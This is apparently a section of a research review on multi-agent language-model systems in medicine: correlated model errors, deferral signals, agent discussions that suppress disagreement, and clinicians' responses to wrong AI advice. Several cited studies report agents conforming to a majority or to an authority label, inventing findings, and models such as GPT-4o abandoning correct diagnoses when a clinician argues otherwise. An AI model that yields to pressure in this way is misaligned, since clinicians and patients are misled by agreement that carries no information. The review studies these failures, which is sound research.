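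These figures also show that the formula's first assumption is too simple, because models that are both wrong often give different answers. Suppose the two models in the example are both wrong in 60 cases but give the same answer in only 36. The other 24 become extra conflicts, bringing the total to 104. If the clinician always picks one of the two answers, she gets all 24 wrong and 76 errors remain, as before. The extra conflicts reduce errors only if she notices that both models are wrong and can reject both answers, so a display that makes her choose between them removes the benefit.

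Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models of the same family and 0.46 between families, for 15 recent models on a mix of general questions. On a harder set the overall average was 0.38. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula that turns a correlation $\rho$ into a rate of joint errors. For two models with the same error rate it is

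$$s = e^2 + \rho\,e(1-e)$$

The first term is what independent errors would produce, and the second is the excess over that. The table applies published correlations to the assumed 100 errors per 1,000 cases, with $r=0.8$ and $c=0$, and treats every joint error as a shared one. The correlations come from different tasks, none of them clinical, so the rows are illustrative and do not rank the designs.

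| Pair of models or agents | $\rho$ | Shared errors | Conflicts | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 0 | 10 | 180 | 46 |
| Different families (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.26 | 33 | 133 | 60 |
| Same family (Gorbett and colleagues) | 0.36 | 42 | 115 | 65 |
| Different families (Chen) | 0.46 | 51 | 97 | 71 |
| Skeptic and advocate on one model (Ji) | 0.52 | 57 | 86 | 74 |
| Same family (Chen) | 0.53 | 58 | 85 | 75 |
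| Advocate and expert on one model (Ji) | 0.86 | 87 | 25 | 92 |

The assumption of 60 shared errors is therefore somewhat pessimistic for different models, but it may be optimistic for two similar roles on one model. In tests by Gorbett and colleagues, disagreement with a second model exposed 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's errors, close to the 40% in the example with 60 shared errors. Their figures, including their correlations in the table, come from classifiers that read the models' internal activity, though the models' written answers had similarly correlated errors.

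They also found that choosing models from different families made little difference to the rate of shared errors. With one type of classifier, both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different ones. With another type, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, and a less accurate second model can cancel the benefit by raising the first term.

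Adding more models has limited benefit because their errors tend to overlap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. Their errors were so correlated that the nine carried about as much information as two independent models. On the main test set, unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would have reached 99.99%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) found that twelve models all missed the same 107 of 3,076 medical exam questions, or 3.5%. If their errors had been independent, they would have had almost no misses in common. Some of the 107 may have faulty answer keys, but a clinician can't count on a large panel's outputs to conflict whenever an answer is wrong.

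In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. Majority voting cannot identify which dissenting model is right, but an expert who sees the conflicting answers might. Whether she does depends on $r$, which cannot be measured by testing models alone.

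### What a hospital can see

In daily use, a hospital sees how often its models conflict but does not know $e$ or $s$. Eighty conflicts in 1,000 cases could come from two models that each make 40 errors and share none, or from two that each make 100 and share 60. The cases on which the models agree contain no errors with the first pair and 60 with the second. To tell which situation it is in, the hospital has to check a sample of the agreed cases against the correct answers.

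Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial check for shared errors that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Each model is given a claim and its opposite separately, for example that the ulcer has healed and that it has not. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is true. In three of their test sets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted in their written answers were false, but the check could prove only 2% to 11% false. It misses errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

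### How researchers score a deferral signal

A system can also use conflict as a *deferral signal*, a score that ranks its answers by how doubtful they are, to decide which to defer. The signal can be the share of agents that chose the same option, or how often one model repeats its answer when asked again. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, warns that a repeated answer can still be wrong, since errors that a model makes confidently also appear in other companies' models more often than chance would explain.

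Researchers score such signals with the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that the signal marks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more doubtful than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. A signal no better than chance scores 50% and a perfect one scores 100%.

The example shows how shared errors lower the AUROC. Suppose the system gives the first model's answer and flags it as doubtful when the second model disagrees. If the models' errors are independent, the system flags 90 of the first model's 100 errors and 90 of its 900 correct answers, for an AUROC of 90%. If the models share 60 errors, it flags 40 of the errors and 40 of the correct answers, and the AUROC drops to 68%. That is close to the 62% to 69% that Nguyen and colleagues measured for medical agents that had not yet read each other's analyses.

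Researchers use *coverage*, the share of cases that the system answers without deferring, to estimate how many cases a hospital's clinicians will receive, which the AUROC doesn't measure. They report coverage with the error rate among the cases the system answers. The results below assume that the system defers every conflict in the example.

| | Coverage | Errors among retained answers |
|---|---|---|
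| No deferral | 100% | 10.0% |
| Independent errors | 82% | 1.2% |
| 60 shared errors | 92% | 6.5% |

The last row has the higher coverage and so the lighter workload, but 60 of the original 100 errors remain. A fair comparison holds coverage fixed. Nguyen and colleagues fixed it at 80% and found that one system's error rate among retained answers was 10.2% or 15.5%, depending on which votes served as the signal, compared with 16.7% with no deferral.

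Disagreement between only two or three agents is also a coarse signal. To bring coverage from 92% down to 80% in the example, the system would have to defer another 120 cases on which the models agree, and it would pick them at random because it has no basis for choosing between them. The clinician would read 120 more cases, about eight of which the models got wrong, and the error rate among the retained answers would stay at about 6.5%.

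## Benchmark tests: how much disagreement survives until a clinician sees it

The calculations so far assume that the clinician learns of every conflict between two models. In most medical multi-agent systems, though, the agents consult one another before the clinician sees anything. Researchers have measured how much disagreement disappears during this consultation, mostly by running such systems on exam questions with known answers. None of these tests had a clinician adjudicate a conflict, so they don't show how clinicians would handle the disagreements that remain.

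### An audit of the agents' discussions

Zhu and colleagues built an audit method, MedAgentAudit, that examines the discussion as well as the final answer. They collected 3,600 logs from six systems, including MedAgents. A language model listed what went wrong in 720 of the logs, and two clinical experts sorted its labels into ten types of failure. Two experts independently checked another 360 logs and found no other types. They largely agreed on which failures each log contained (Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

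Another language model, the auditor, then looked for the ten failures in 14,400 new cases. These covered six sets of text and image questions, and the models ranged from a small open one to GPT-5.2. To test the auditor, medical experts reviewed 200 steps where it had reported a failure and 200 where it had not. They rejected 48 of the reported failures and found six it had missed. About a quarter of the reported failures may therefore be false alarms, and the higher rates below are probably overestimates.

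| Failure | What happens | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated initial views | Agents restate their first opinions without adding evidence | 98.42% |
| Authority bias | The deciding agent accepts an opinion because of the role attached to it | 28.76% |
| Invented findings | An agent misreads the case or reports something that is not in it | 16.63% |
| Unresolved conflicts | Agents make incompatible claims and carry on | 9.33% |
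| Neglected contradictions | The deciding agent overlooks incompatible reasons behind the opinions it combines | 5.48% |
| Suppressed correct minority | The final answer keeps a wrong majority view over a correct minority one | 5.11% |

The first figure is less serious than it looks, because it counts every case in which an agent merely repeated itself at any point, and an agent that was right to begin with may have nothing to add. But it does mean that agents that agree again in a second round have seldom rechecked the patient's data.

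The two rates near 5% are shares of all cases, including those in which no agent disagreed, so they understate how often a system suppresses a correct minority view when there is one. The summarising agent neglected a contradiction 3% of the time in the first round and 70% of the time in the third, while authority bias rose from 35% to 69%. Zhu and colleagues conclude that later summaries increasingly present the earlier discussion as if someone had already checked it. Selection probably explains part of the rise, because several of the systems stop once the agents agree, which leaves the third round with the hardest cases, the ones a clinician would most want to see.

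In one logged case, an agent chose the correct answer, A, for a pathology image but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the picture as an exposed surgical site. The agents built on this description in their discussion and unanimously chose the wrong answer, B. A clinician who saw only the result would have had no conflict to investigate. The first analysis would have shown her the correct answer and a description she could disprove by looking at the image.

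In one case of authority bias, two specialist agents kept to the same answer about a pelvic scan, but the summarising agent followed the agent labelled "Radiology", even though all three ran on the same model.

Discussion reduced disagreement but did not reliably improve accuracy. GPT-5.2 alone answered 77 of 100 questions about research abstracts correctly, and the six systems built on it scored between 67 and 72. On a harder exam, Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 66, and the systems built on it scored between 69 and 73.

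### Votes before and after the agents consult

Nguyen and colleagues recorded each agent's vote twice to measure how much disagreement disappeared between votes. Three agents in different roles first analysed a question and voted without seeing one another's work. They then read a short summary of all three analyses and voted again. The questions came from MedQA, a set modelled on the American licensing exam, and from the Vietnamese exam set.

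| Model and exam | Agents disagree, before | Agents disagree, after | Unanimous and wrong, before | Unanimous and wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, MedQA | 18.8% | 3.2% | 8.2% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MedQA | 9.7% | 3.9% | 5.4% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MedQA | 44.2% | 16.3% | 11.2% | 24.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, Vietnamese | 27.7% | 5.1% | 14.6% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, Vietnamese | 20.6% | 9.2% | 19.1% | 25.7% |
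| Llama-3.1-8B, Vietnamese | 59.4% | 34.9% | 14.5% | 30.1% |

In the first row, a clinician who saw only the final votes would have seen about a sixth as many disagreements. Accuracy hardly improved, with the final answer within 1.2 percentage points of a simple majority of the first votes in all six tests.

Agreement therefore became a much worse guide to errors. Its AUROC as a deferral signal fell from 62–69% to 54–57%, close to chance. On MedQA, unanimous final answers were right 81–94% of the time when the agents had agreed from the start, but only 58–63% of the time when the first vote had split two to one. The final vote is three to none in both cases, so the clinician cannot use it to tell them apart.

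The signal disappears because the agents move towards the majority whether or not it is right. When one agent disagreed with the other two, it adopted their answer in 59% to 72% of cases if it had been right and 63% to 78% if it had been wrong. Nguyen and colleagues tested this explanation by simulating the second vote. When lone dissenters gave way at the same rate whether they were right or wrong, the AUROC was 54% to 57%, close to the observed result. When only wrong dissenters gave way, it stayed at 61% to 68%, even though the agents ended up unanimous about as often.

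Two attempted fixes did not prevent the AUROC from falling. It fell from 68% to 57% with three different models, and from 63% to 55% when the agents read one another's full analyses instead of a summary.

These findings favour showing clinicians the agents' first votes, which the system has already produced. Even among answers that ended up unanimous, the first votes helped to separate right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 59% to 67%. Marking every answer for which an agent had changed its vote worked about as well. MDTRoom, the display that Kuai and colleagues tested with clinicians, already marks such changes.

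However, the clinician would have more work. With Qwen3-32B on MedQA, she would have to settle about 19 disagreements in every 100 questions instead of three. In the two-to-one splits among them, the majority was right 61% of the time, so she would have to be right more often than that to improve on the majority answer. She would have room to do so, since at least one of the three analyses contained the right answer in 88% of these splits.

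A hospital that only wants to be warned when an answer is doubtful may not need a team of agents. Nguyen and colleagues also asked a single model each question five times. The agreement among its answers had an AUROC of 66% to 78%, and on MedQA its most frequent answer was more accurate than the team's. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the single model ran at a setting that made its answers more varied. All the models were also fairly small open models, and exam questions have four fixed options. Larger models might keep a correct minority answer more often, but Nguyen and colleagues did not test any.

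### The chair's instructions

The decision that reaches the clinician can also depend on a few lines of instructions to the agent that chairs the discussion. *Consistent but Biased* (Bai, Zhang and Wang, 2026) simulated a spine surgery department of seven agents discussing 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. Bai and colleagues generated the case reports and risk assessments once and reused them word for word, changing only the instructions to the chair and its deputy.

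The chair decided to operate immediately in 57% of runs when given no personality, 93% when told to be autocratic, 52% when consultative and 2% when avoidant. Surgery remained the plan in 88% to 100% of runs, so the instructions mostly changed when to operate. The invented case of the woman whose ulcer bled also depends on timing, and the chair's personality could plausibly determine her restart date in the same way.

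These strong prompts told the autocratic chair to dismiss objections and the avoidant chair to magnify risks. Prompts that described only the chair's character, without any rules of conduct, still produced 57% of the autocratic effect and 76% of the avoidant effect. The instructions also affected the amount of dissent in the log. The deputy raised 3.4 objections per run under a neutral chair and 1.0 under an autocratic one, partly because its own prompt told it to soften its disagreement. If a physician counted objections to judge how contentious a case was, the count would partly reflect the prompt.

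Running the system again is not a safeguard. Three runs of the same case all agreed in 50% of cases with a neutral chair and 85% with an autocratic one. Almost all of the extra agreement comes from the autocratic chair's leaning towards one answer. A chair that chooses to operate in 93% of runs, whatever the patient's condition, would give the same answer three times in about 80% of cases ($0.93^3 \approx 0.8$).

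One case involved a 75-year-old man whose walking was getting worse. His record pointed to both a compressed spinal cord and hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The neutral chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. His real doctors also operated on his neck first, but his walking kept getting worse, and they later put in a shunt to drain the fluid. The neutral chair's inconsistency would have been a useful warning to a clinician. Bai and colleagues treat the published decisions as one team's choices, not as correct answers. The sample is also small, at 20 short case reports.

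### Recommendations that are missing

A model can do harm by leaving something out, but exam questions mostly test whether it picks the right option. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tested 31 models on 100 real questions that primary-care doctors had sent to specialists. Physicians rated how much harm would result from wrongly taking, or failing to take, each of 4,249 possible actions. Omissions made up 50.2% of the models' harmful errors and 76.6% of the severe ones.

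NOHARM also tested teams in which one model drafted a plan and one or two others revised it in turn to make it safer. The five best three-model teams scored 8.0 points higher on a 100-point safety scale than the five best single models. Teams with more varied models, from more companies, tended to be safer. Wu and colleagues tried many more teams than single models, so comparing the top five of each probably overstates the teams' advantage somewhat.

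This result favours merging, since the later models rewrote the plan and no clinician saw a conflict. Teamwork also produced a better result here than in the exam studies, probably because a second model can add a missing test to an open-ended plan but can only keep or change the answer to a multiple-choice question.

Most omissions would not show up as conflicts. Suppose the gastroenterology agent recommends testing the woman for *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that causes many stomach ulcers, and the cardiology agent doesn't mention it. The physician can follow both recommendations, so they do not conflict. A display that showed only contradictions would include the disagreement over when to restart the anticoagulant but leave out the test. If neither agent mentioned the test, even a full comparison of their recommendations would not reveal the omission.

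A display could instead list every action that any agent recommended and show which agents left it out. This would expose an omission if at least one agent had recommended the missing action. But models in NOHARM recommended between 5 and 14 actions per case on average, so two lists would seldom match, and many differences would be harmless. An agent may also leave out an action that falls outside its role. The system could ask each agent whether it supports the actions it didn't mention, which would turn some omissions into real conflicts. But the agents might then agree with whatever they were shown, as the lone dissenters did in the consultation study.

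### After the clinician gives her view

Tests support the concern about MDTRoom that an agent's opinion is no longer independent once a clinician has given hers. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 21 versions of eight models 61 difficult published cases. Each model first listed possible diagnoses on its own. It then received the same case with a clinician's reasoning and an instruction to do its own analysis.

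The model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. When the clinician's list contained the correct diagnosis, models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Some of that gain is copying, since models included the correct diagnosis 5.4 points less often on average when the clinician's list left it out. The drop was almost 30 points for GPT-4o, an older model, and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

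Lopez and colleagues also had a simulated clinician argue with the models. GPT-4o switched every time when it was wrong and the clinician argued for the right diagnosis, but it also switched 97% of the time when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. A clinician can therefore learn almost nothing from its agreement after an argument. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned before answering gave up a correct diagnosis only 6% to 7% of the time, but they also accepted only 26% to 28% of valid corrections. A clinician who spots a real error may therefore be unable to get these models to change their output.

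These were single models, and the clinicians were simulated. The closest test of a multi-agent system is a small study by Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026), *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*. They inserted AI-written hints, in place of human advice, into a consultation between agents. Accuracy rose from 50% to 60% with a correct, reasoned hint and fell to 48% with a wrong one, a drop small enough to be chance.

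A display that lets a clinician correct an agent should label the outputs that follow her correction. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's opinion before entering one's own, at least with models that readily conform. Admitting doubt to the model also helps. In tests on three models, adding that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning recovered most of the accuracy lost to misleading input without reducing the benefit of good input.

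### Agreement on cases that divide physicians

Agreement among AI recommendations can also hide a choice on which physicians disagree. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) wrote 50 dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options that favour different values. In one, the physician must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. Twenty-five American physicians each made one choice per case, and 12 models answered every case ten times.

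In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option. Yet in 82% of the cases, a typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten. The models' answers did not vary more on the cases that divided the physicians. In their explanations, the models usually mentioned the values on both sides before recommending the same option again.

If three agents running on the same model all recommend restarting the anticoagulant, their agreement may reflect how that model usually weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a bleed. The physician would see no sign that her colleagues might disagree.

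Agents running on different models could reveal such a choice. Chandak and colleagues estimated each model's priorities from its decisions and found that the models differed about as much as the physicians did. Four models gave the patient's autonomy between 6% and 13% of the total weight, compared with 44% for the physicians taken together. These estimates are rough, because when other physicians relabelled which values each option served, the top priority stayed the same for only six of the 12 models.

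Chandak and colleagues asked every model to answer as an experienced physician, so they did not test whether specialist roles would make copies of one model disagree. Bai and colleagues cite a simulated tumour board in which specialist roles changed GPT-5's language but not its decisions. If this result holds more widely, cardiology and gastroenterology agents built on the same model may conflict over values less often than their roles suggest.

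## Experiments with clinicians given wrong AI advice

A display of conflicts is useful only if it helps clinicians catch errors they would otherwise miss. Its value therefore depends on how many AI errors they already catch when checking a single output, which the worked example assumed to be 40%. Researchers have tested how many they catch by giving clinicians one AI answer per case, sometimes a wrong one. These experiments are indirect evidence about conflict displays, but they show the detection rate a display has to improve on.

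### How much wrong advice costs

For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and his team recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the physicians saw the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the team planted errors in the recommendations for three cases.

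*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that got worse through the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The AI recommendation instead named amyotrophic lateral sclerosis and cited an electrical muscle test that did not appear in the case. According to the trial's registry entry, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors were meant to be subtle but identifiable by trained doctors.

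Physicians given accurate AI advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians given accurate advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed advice.

These averages cover all six cases, but both groups received good advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the drop was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

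However, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice and had no group without advice. Part of the gap is therefore the benefit of right advice, and only the rest is harm from wrong advice. Since all the participants took the course, the trial also can't show whether the course protected them.

An older American experiment did include unaided judgements. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues asked 457 clinicians in 13 states to assess patients with acute respiratory failure. Bihorac reports that the clinicians' accuracy fell 11.3 points below their unaided baseline when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model. Highlighting the areas of the chest X-ray that the model had used helped little. Accuracy with these explanations was still down by 9.1 points, according to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026).

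A loss of this size applies only when the AI is wrong. If a model gives wrong advice in 5% of cases and accuracy in those cases falls by 28 percentage points, average accuracy is 1.4 points lower than it would be with a model that never erred. Experiments that plant errors in half the cases measure how clinicians respond to wrong advice, but clinicians using a good model would see wrong advice much less often.

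### Errors corrected and errors introduced

Studies with real models show the benefit as well as the harm. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had 13 ear specialists classify 100 images of the eardrum as chronic middle ear infection, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later, the specialists classified the same images again with a model's answer beside each one. The model was right on 95 of the 100.

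In 499 of the 1,300 readings, the specialist's first answer differed from the model's. On the second reading, the specialists gave the model's answer in 79.2% of these cases and were right 95.9% of the time. When their second answer still differed from the model's, they were right 31.7% of the time. In all, they corrected 384 errors and changed 46 correct answers to wrong ones. Their accuracy rose from 64% to 90%, and the median reading took three seconds both times.

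The count of 46 overstates the harm from the AI. Only 13 of these errors followed a disagreement in which the specialist had been right and the model wrong. In the other 33, the specialist's first answer had matched the model's correct one, so the model did not mislead anyone. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 errors to specialists' inconsistency when reading the same image twice. Some of the 384 corrections could also have come from this inconsistency, or from three months of further practice, since everyone read the images without AI first.

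The published counts also allow an estimate of how many of the model's errors the specialists caught. The model was wrong on five images, and 13 specialists read each one, giving 65 readings. They ended with the right answer in 33 to 38 of these (51% to 58%). The estimate is a range because the counts do not show every individual change of answer.

| Group | Gave the AI's answer after first differing from it | AI errors caught | Conflicts they would need to settle correctly |
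|---|---|---|---|
| Otology professors | 65.8% | 73% | 87% |
| Senior residents | 84.0% | 56–68% | 78–84% |
| Junior residents | 79.7% | 32–40% | 66–70% |

The last column applies the earlier threshold for a worthwhile second model, $r > (1+c)/2$, to the catch rates in the previous column. The assumed catch rate of 40% fits the junior residents. The professors already catch most errors, so they have the least to gain from a second model and would have to adjudicate very well to gain anything. Five images and three professors give only a rough estimate, but the difference between the groups is large.

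Two other studies counted changes in both directions. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists read lung specimens with and without a model that was wrong in only 2.3% of the readings. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing an AI answer with cited sources.

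| Task | Answers | Errors corrected | Errors introduced | Introduced after wrong AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ear images | 1,300 | 384 | 46 | 13 |
| Lung specimens | 5,264 | 477 | 32 | 12 |
| Skin disease questions | 736 | 110 | 23 | 17 |

There were five to fifteen times as many corrections as new errors. This ratio mostly reflects how often the models were right, so it does not show that the clinicians were good at spotting wrong advice.

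Chanda and colleagues found that physicians switched to the AI's answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right (correct adherence), and kept their own answer 64.6% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong (corrective override). The ear specialists' counts work out to about 85% for correct adherence and 70% for corrective override. On this evidence, clinicians who start with the right answer give it up about a third of the time when an AI output contradicts it.

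### Experience, explanations and who goes first

In the study by Chanda and colleagues, the sources cited for a wrong AI answer sometimes led physicians to abandon a correct answer of their own. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI answer in its citations, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one citation supported it. Citations also helped physicians accept correct advice, which they adopted 76.9% of the time when they saw support for it and 34.0% when they did not.

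The physicians judged the citations themselves, so the direction of causation is unclear. A physician already leaning towards the AI's answer may find support for it in an ambiguous passage. The result is still a reason for caution about displays that show conflicting recommendations side by side with their evidence. If the cardiology agent and the gastroenterology agent each cite a study that seems to support their recommendation, the physician cannot tell which agent is right just because it has a citation.

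Experience appears to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) compared 623 lay people with 153 primary care physicians. The lay people decided whether a skin mark was a melanoma or a harmless mole. The physicians had the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph. Everyone saw AI predictions in one of four forms: the prediction with a confidence level, a heat map of the relevant parts of the image, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language model.

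Written explanations had the largest effect on lay people, whose accuracy rose 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell 21.1 points when it was wrong. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his university department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests this is because experts can check an explanation against what they know, but for a less experienced user "the explanation itself may become part of the evidence".

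The physicians' apparent resilience is only weakly reassuring, because without AI they put the right disease first in just 11.5% of cases, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students and found that more of them deferred to the AI. But the researchers counted participants as deferential if they never answered correctly when the AI was wrong. This measure partly reflects skill at dermatology, since each participant saw only two or three wrong predictions, and someone who ignored the AI but found those images too difficult would also count as deferential.

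It is also unclear which format suits clinicians best. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with a bare prediction and 17.7 with a written explanation, but a difference of that size could easily be chance ($p = 0.268$). Zewe nevertheless writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news report on the study, that clinicians did best with a bare prediction. Written explanations did bring the physicians' confidence more into line with their accuracy.

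*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies, only two of which took place in real clinical settings. Thirteen tested whether explanations improved clinicians' performance with AI. Five found that they did, six found no effect and two found that they made it worse. In three studies, explanations did more harm when the AI was wrong. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them did worse.

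Expertise had mixed effects too. Jackson and colleagues found nine studies in which AI helped experts and non-experts about equally, six in which it helped non-experts more and two in which it helped experts more. Two studies reported that experts were less likely to follow wrong advice. However, expertise does not always protect against harmful advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), most physicians did not notice an AI steering them towards harmful choices.

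Another possible safeguard is to have clinicians form their own view before they see the AI's advice. Xu and colleagues tested both orders. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher when they saw its advice first. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first, although the order made no significant difference to final accuracy once everyone had seen the same information.

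Other experiments give little support to the recommendation that clinicians record their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Bihorac describes one in which 48 physicians listened to heart sounds while an AI became steadily less reliable. Recording their own judgement first did not improve their overall accuracy. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, reasoning scores did not differ significantly between clinicians who judged the case first and those who saw the AI's advice first.

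When AI recommendations conflict, it could matter whether the physician sees them before or after forming her own plan, but none of these experiments tested this. A physician who first sees "restart now" and "wait four weeks" may think only about the date and, like the agents, overlook the choice of drug. If she forms her own plan first, she at least has a chance to consider the drug.

### Whether "automation bias" is the right name

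Some of what these experiments measure may not be bias. Any physician who relies on a good source will make mistakes when that source is wrong, as she would with a faulty laboratory result. Suppose she is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions, a model is right on 90%, and their errors are independent. In 100 cases they will disagree on 34, with the model right in 27 and the physician right in seven. If she can't tell these cases apart, her best policy is to follow the model every time, even though she will then be wrong in all seven. An experiment limited to those seven cases would show that she never overrode wrong advice.

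On this view, "automation bias" is a misleading name for the ordinary effect of wrong information. The best evidence for the objection is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), an experiment in which 265 physicians received chest X-rays with diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI system or an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice lowered accuracy under both labels. The radiologists in the study rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but the label did not change their accuracy. The physicians' errors were therefore not due to a special trust in machines.

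Chanda and colleagues argue that automation bias in the strict sense would mean that physicians adopt nearly all advice and resist almost none, whereas the physicians in their study resisted wrong advice about two times in three. Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, object more broadly to judging clinical AI by how much clinicians trust or rely on it, because such measures often miss when the AI is useful to them.

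The objection does not explain every case. In the myasthenia case, the antibody results were evidence against the AI's diagnosis, and the AI cited a test that did not exist. A physician who accepted the diagnosis failed to use better information she already had.

One radiology experiment also kept the AI results the same and changed only what would happen to them afterwards. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays four times, with at least a month between sessions, and decided which patients needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three they saw identical sham AI results, 12 of which were wrong. The researchers told them in one session that the AI results would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete them.

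| Error | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |
| Needless scans for patients the AI called abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |

The radiologists agreed with wrong AI results more often when the results stayed on file. Only the difference in needless scans was statistically significant, and with five radiologists in the analysis, it amounts to about two readings out of 40. The researchers suggest that agreeing with a recorded AI result feels safer, partly because of legal liability. That pressure is unrelated to what the result shows about the patient, so it cannot be an ordinary effect of wrong information. But it accounted for only a small part of the extra errors, most of which occurred even when the radiologists expected the hospital to delete the results.

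If a hospital kept two conflicting outputs on file, the physician would have to overrule one of them whatever she decided. The pressure to agree with the AI might then cancel out, or it might push her towards the more cautious recommendation, which would be easier to defend if the patient came to harm.

The dispute over the name matters because the two explanations imply different effects from showing clinicians that AI agents disagree. If clinicians go wrong because they have one source and no reason to doubt it, a contrary answer from a second agent gives them a reason. If they go wrong because they don't check, the conflict helps only when it sends them back to the chart, and they may check even less in cases where the agents agree. The experiments suggest that both happen, but don't show how much each contributes.

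### Whether the clinician improves on the AI

In the ear study, the specialists reached 90% accuracy with the model's help, but the model alone was right on 95% of the images. They would have made fewer errors if they had copied every answer. Such results are common. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, from medicine and other fields, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' $g$:

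$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{comparison}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference between two average scores, and $s$ is their pooled standard deviation. $J$ is slightly below 1 and corrects for small samples. A positive $g$ means the combination of human and AI did better than the comparison.

| People and AI together, compared with | $g$ |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
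| The better of the two, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, where people were stronger | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the AI was stronger | −0.54 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in which people used an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

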